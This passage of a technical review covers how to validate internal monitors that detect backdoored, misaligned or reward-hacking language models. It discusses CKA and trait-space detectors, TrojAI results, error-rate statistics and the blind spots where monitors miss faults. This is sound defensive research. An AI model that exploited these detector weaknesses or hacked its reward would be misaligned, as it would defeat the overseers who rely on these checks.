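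The most informative control matches a harmful change with a harmless one of about the same size. The trait-space study fine-tuned each of four language models on reckless answers to prompts about extreme sports and, separately, on cautious answers to the same prompts. Along the seven trait directions that the monitor uses, the cautious training moved the representation 72% as far as the reckless training did in LLaMA, and 65% as far in Qwen. The monitor still flagged only 0.9% of the safe checkpoints and missed 6.2% of the dangerous ones overall, but in Qwen it missed four of the eight dangerous checkpoints.

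This control would be harder for CKA to pass. The trait-space monitor uses seven numbers, so it can distinguish two changes of equal size in different directions. In two LLaMA runs that had moved equally far along the main axis of change, 4.0% and 29.2% of answers were misaligned, and only the full set of seven numbers distinguished the runs. CKA gives one number without a direction, so if cautious and reckless training lower it by similar amounts, no threshold will separate them.

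The builder also needs to test the detector on faults of known strength. Kaplan fine-tuned language models on medical advice and varied the share of harmful advice (the dose) from none to all, which shows the smallest dose a method can detect. He notes that neither a null test nor a series of doses measured in behaviour has been reported for the internal monitors he reviewed, including the trait-space monitor.

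The test plan also has to state the settings in which the behavioural labels were obtained, because changing them can change the labels. In his experiments, with step-by-step reasoning switched on, Qwen3.5-9B behaved the same after training on up to 75% harmful advice as after training on correct advice alone. Yet its internal readings, which he took with the trait-space study's own code, moved steadily as the share of harmful advice rose. When he switched reasoning off, the answers of the same trained models shifted as well. An internal detector that raised an alarm at 50% harmful advice would therefore be wrong if the labels came from answers given with reasoning on, but right if they came from answers given with it off.

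### Holding out architectures, tasks and layers

Random splits are too easy a test of whether a detector carries over to new architectures and tasks. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) tuned a detector on TrojAI's public models by repeatedly setting aside a random tenth of them, then trained it on all of them with the chosen setting. This is a reasonable way to choose a setting, but a random tenth usually contains the same architectures and tasks as the other nine tenths, so it cannot show how the detector would perform on a new one.

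A
 transfer test leaves every model of one architecture out of development, as *The Cross-Architecture Substrate* (2026) did with whole families of image encoders. The same test is then repeated for each task and layer. Changing one of these at a time shows which change causes a failure, but changing several together is closer to real use and can reveal failures that the single changes miss. Suppose clean models have an average CKA score of 0.80 and the detector flags any model below 0.70. If a new architecture and a new task each lower the average by 0.06, clean models with only one of these changes still average 0.74. Clean models with both average 0.68, so the detector flags most of them.

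A CKA detector needs a separate test on models whose training settings were held out. Reese and colleagues report that many TrojAI detectors performed well despite changes in architecture and source data but were extremely sensitive to learning rate, number of training passes, model accuracy and trigger features. The organisers also tested detectors from three image classification rounds on models from the other rounds. One team's detector did well on its own round but poorly on the rounds before and after. Another team's detectors became more general with each round. The teams had to do substantial new work to move between fields, such as from images to language.

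A hold-out by fault strength is cheap to add. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, studied language models that learn to exploit the rule by which their answers are scored instead of doing the task. They fitted their monitor only on models whose fine-tuning data contained either no such examples or nothing else, and tested it on mixtures in between. The monitor reads the last four layers and flags an answer when its estimated probability of reward hacking is at least 0.5. The table gives F1, the harmonic mean of the true positive rate and the share of alarms that are correct, with GPT-4o's verdicts on the answers as the reference:

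| Reward-hacking share of training data | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

Testing only Llama would give a misleading picture of which cases are hardest to detect. Weak cases are the hardest in Llama, but in Qwen the fully trained model has the lowest F1, even though the monitor was fitted on that condition. During step-by-step reasoning, the signal starts high and declines in Llama but rises towards the end in Qwen. A monitor that read only the first part of the reasoning would therefore suit Llama better than Qwen, and a CKA detector that reads one fixed token position could have the same problem.

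The study rightly kept the threshold and layer rule constant across families, but it fitted a separate monitor for each one. The results therefore show that the method works in three families, but not whether a monitor fitted on Llama would work on Qwen. F1 also doesn't measure the false positive rate. If a monitor catches 90 of 100 bad answers and raises 10 false alarms, its F1 is 0.90 whether there were 100 good answers or 1,000, but its false positive rate is 10% in the first case and 1% in the second. Wilhelm and colleagues list the single benchmark, the few model families and the use of a language model as judge among the study's limitations.

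The trait-space study separated its data more strictly. It built a monitor for each of four language models using four kinds of fine-tuning data: insecure code, a mostly harmless set with some harmful requests, bad medical advice and school mathematics. It then tested the monitors on number sequences with negative associations, risky financial advice and subtle misinformation. Across 468 checkpoints from 36 training runs, the monitors missed 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 2.0% of safe ones, with an AUROC of 0.989.

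Those test sets may have been fairly easy, because two of the three consist of harmful advice, as does one of the four sets used to build the monitor. When the researchers held out each of the original four sets in turn, balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive and true negative rates) was only 71.7%. When the monitor was built without the medical advice set, it missed 85% of that set's dangerous checkpoints in LLaMA and all of them in Qwen and Gemma.

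Another test suggests why. When the researchers left all three kinds of harmful advice out of the development data but added the number sequences and the reckless sports answers, the monitors missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. When they removed the sports answers too, the monitors missed 68.0%. This left hardly any dangerous checkpoints in the development data for LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma, but Mistral still had 65, and its monitor missed only 1.9%. The development data apparently need to include enough strong faults for every model, even if those faults differ in subject from the ones to be found.

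### Three results for every held-out setting

For each held-out setting, the builder should report error rates for the unchanged threshold, for a threshold reset on a few clean models, and for a full refit. A single figure for "performance on a new architecture" can otherwise conceal a great deal of extra work. The trait-space study comes close to this scheme. These are its results for one type of monitor, a random forest, as the share of dangerous checkpoints missed and the share of safe ones flagged:

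| New setting | Unchanged threshold | Threshold reset | Full refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same models, all weights trained | 21.7% missed, 0% flagged | 8.9% missed, 2.6% flagged | – |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion parameters | 100% missed, 0% flagged | 38.2% missed, 0% flagged | 16.4% missed, 0% flagged |
| Phi-4, 14 billion parameters | 0% missed, 7.4% flagged | 0% missed, 4.4% flagged | 0% missed, 5.9% flagged |

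The first row concerns a change in training method. The development runs used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. Training all the weights changed the representation within about 10 steps instead of 60. The ranking was still good, with an AUROC of 0.93, but the scores were too low for the old threshold. On the larger Qwen model, the AUROC was still 0.83, but the unchanged monitor raised no alarms.

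The figures for the reset thresholds are best cases, because the researchers chose those thresholds using the test labels. A user with only clean models could not do that, but could set the threshold at the lowest CKA score among n clean models, if low scores are suspicious. A new clean model of the same kind would then have, on average, a 1/(n + 1) chance of scoring below the threshold, or 4.8% for 20 models. An unlucky sample of 20 could give a much higher false-alarm rate, and the user could not measure how many faults the threshold misses with clean models alone.

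Performance on familiar models is also a poor guide to which detector will transfer. In the main test, a simple linear monitor missed 16.6% of dangerous checkpoints, compared with 1.8% for the random forest. On the larger Qwen model, with the threshold unchanged, the linear monitor missed 34.5% and the random forest missed all of them.

Refitting a monitor may not be enough if the starting model is already misaligned. In that case, the unchanged monitor raised no alarms. After recalibration, a low cutoff flagged everything, and one of the better settings missed 21% of dangerous checkpoints while flagging 10% of safe ones. The monitor measures change since the start of training, so a fault that is already present is part of its baseline. A CKA detector that compares checkpoints with a starting model has the same limitation.

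### Comparison with simpler signals

A CKA detector is worth using only if it finds faults that a signal that takes less compute misses, or raises fewer false alarms. The comparison should use the same held-out models and the same false positive rate. Suitable baselines include differences between the models' outputs, similarity of their weights, the Mahalanobis distance and linear probes.

The trait-space study shows how informative such comparisons can be. Training loss, which takes no extra work to record, missed 47.0% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 15.9% of safe ones. The total distance the average activation had moved missed 24.0% of dangerous checkpoints at a 2.0% false positive rate, the same as the full monitor's. Seven random directions missed 43.9%, so the choice of traits mattered, not just the number of directions.

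CKA has already done worse than other methods in some comparisons of this kind. In *Training Leaves Traces*, it identified descendants of a model with an AUROC of 0.83 among small networks and 0.86 among small language models. SVCCA, a variant of CCA that first discards low-variance directions, reached 1.00 and 0.99 using activations from the same networks. The distilled students may explain much of the gap, since they learned to imitate the original but count as unrelated. In the language model test, however, they accounted for only 3 of the 24 unrelated pairs. Even if all three had scored higher than every true descendant, the AUROC would have been 0.875, so CKA must also have scored some independently trained models above some descendants. Weight similarity is also a strong alternative for testing provenance, and it produced no false alarms in Tang and colleagues' test.

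The fair baseline for a CKA detector depends on the range of models being tested. Detecting trojans from weights was easier in TrojAI when all the models came from one pretrained source, because any difference from the source stood out. Networks trained from scratch have very different weights even when they are clean.

Linear probes serve a different purpose, since training one usually requires examples of the fault. TrojAI's researchers trained probes on 40 language models to detect when a known backdoor was active. The AUROC averaged 0.935 with the best layer for each backdoor, which slightly overstates performance because they chose that layer by its test results. The average was 0.998 when the attacker's phrase always came immediately after the trigger in training, and 0.865 when it could appear anywhere later. A user looking for an unknown trigger can't train such a probe, but a developer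 can use one for diagnosis. If a probe finds the backdoor at a layer where CKA does not, the information is present, and CKA probably misses it because it gives more weight to large-variance directions.

The same experiment shows why a rival method needs controls too. In one version, the clean texts contained nothing resembling the trigger, and probes did well even on the input embeddings, before any processing by the model. They were probably detecting only the trigger's last word. When the researchers added that word to the clean texts, the probes did no better than chance on the input embeddings. From about the fourth layer onwards, they did well in both versions.

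### How many models are enough

If a detector raises no false alarms on n independent clean models, the one-sided 95% upper limit on its false positive rate is

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

A detector with exactly this false positive rate would have a 5% chance of producing no false alarms on n models. The limit falls slowly:

| Clean models, no false alarms | Upper limit on false positive rate |
|---|---|
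| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% |

A single false alarm raises the number needed for a limit below 1% from 299 to 473. The same formula applies to missed faults. A detector that catches 20 out of 20 independent backdoored models might still miss up to 14% of such models.

All these figures assume independent models, but in many published tests the number of independent models is far smaller than the reported total. TrFP raised no false alarms on 672 unrelated pairs. If those pairs were independent, the upper limit on its false-alarm rate would be 0.4%. Counting only the 21 pairs of families they come from raises the limit to 13%, and even those 21 are not fully independent, because they combine the same seven families. For a claim about new architectures, each architecture counts roughly as one case, however many models of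 it the builder trains.

Checkpoints from one training run are similarly related, so the trait-space study resamples whole runs. It draws 36 runs at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the error rate, many times over. The false positive rate is 2.0%, and the middle 95% of the resampled rates runs from 0.4% to 4.4%. All five false alarms came shortly before a run became dangerous. Only 12 runs stayed harmless throughout, all of them trained on the number sequences, and none raised an alarm. If these 12 runs are treated as independent, the upper limit on the false alarm rate per run is 22%.

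Resampling also fails when the data contain no errors, because every resample will contain none either. For the runs in which all weights were trained, the study reports a false positive rate of 0.0% with an interval from 0.0% to 0.0%. In such cases, the formula above, applied to whole runs, is safer.

The probability that an alarm is real also depends on the share of faulty models among those examined. If 1% of 10,000 models are faulty, a detector with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5% raises 95 real alarms and 495 false ones, so about 16% of alarms are real. A test on 20 clean models that produces no false alarms cannot rule out a false positive rate of 14%, at which only about 6% of alarms would be real. The share of real alarms rises to 49% if the false positive rate is 1%, and to 91% if it is 0.1%.

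A second test can help more than a better threshold. If every flagged model is retested with one that catches 90% of faulty models and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, the second test will confirm about 86 of the 95 true alarms and about 25 of the 495 false ones. Of the models flagged by both tests, 78% are faulty. This holds only if the two tests make errors independently. A natural weakness like those TrojAI found in clean models could cause both tests to flag a harmless model.

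### Permitted uses

The evidence needed depends on how the score will be used. The grades below are again a synthesis, and the numerical requirements would need adjusting for how serious each kind of error is.

| Use | Evidence needed | What the score may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Research description | debiased scores or null calibration, results over several seeds and probe samples | classify a model as safe or faulty |
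| Prompt for human review | a threshold fixed before testing; each architecture, task and layer in the stated range held out; a false positive rate shown to be below about 5%; a measured true positive rate; some gain over simpler signals | clear a model that raised no alarm |
| Automatic decision | all of the above; joint hold-outs; a false positive rate shown to be below 1% or lower, depending on how common faults are; attacks designed against the detector; testing by an outside group | decide about models outside the tested range |

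CKA needs no threshold when it is used for description, as it is in most published work. When it is used to prompt a review, a fairly high error rate can be acceptable if alarms are easy to check. The trait-space study describes its monitor this way, as a lightweight signal for when to run a more demanding behavioural test. In 16 of 24 dangerous runs, the alarm came at the same checkpoint as the misbehaviour, and in four it came later, so the monitor isn't an early warning.

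Automatic decisions, such as rejecting a supplier's model or accusing a company of copying, need much more validation. Under the strictest reading of the formula, showing that the false positive rate is below 1% requires testing 299 independent clean models without a false positive, and the published tests of CKA detectors used a few dozen at most. TrojAI shows that testing on thousands of models is feasible, though mainly when the models are small. Its rounds on large language models had between 12 and 136 test models. The programme also came to rely largely on AUROC, which measures how well a detector ranks models, so even its best results do not establish that a fixed threshold would carry over. Reese and colleagues advise organisations to combine several safeguards rather than depend on one.

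### When to validate again

A validation no longer holds once the models or the detector change. Evidence from the trait-space study and TrojAI suggests repeating it for a new architecture, training method, learning rate, starting model or type of trigger. For CKA, any change to the probe set, layer rule, preprocessing or numerical precision is also a reason to repeat it. A published attack on the detector is another reason, even if nothing else has changed.

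Two routine checks can catch changes that happen without notice, such as a supplier's switch to a new training recipe. The user can rerun the reference pairs after every software update, which should reproduce the old scores almost exactly. The user can also count alarms. If the false positive rate is 5%, a batch of 40 harmless models should produce about two alarms, and six or more would occur by chance only 1.4% of the time. A batch with that many alarms may contain real faults, or the scores of clean models may have shifted. Scoring a few newly trained models known to be clean would help to distinguish the two, and should come before anyone resets the threshold.
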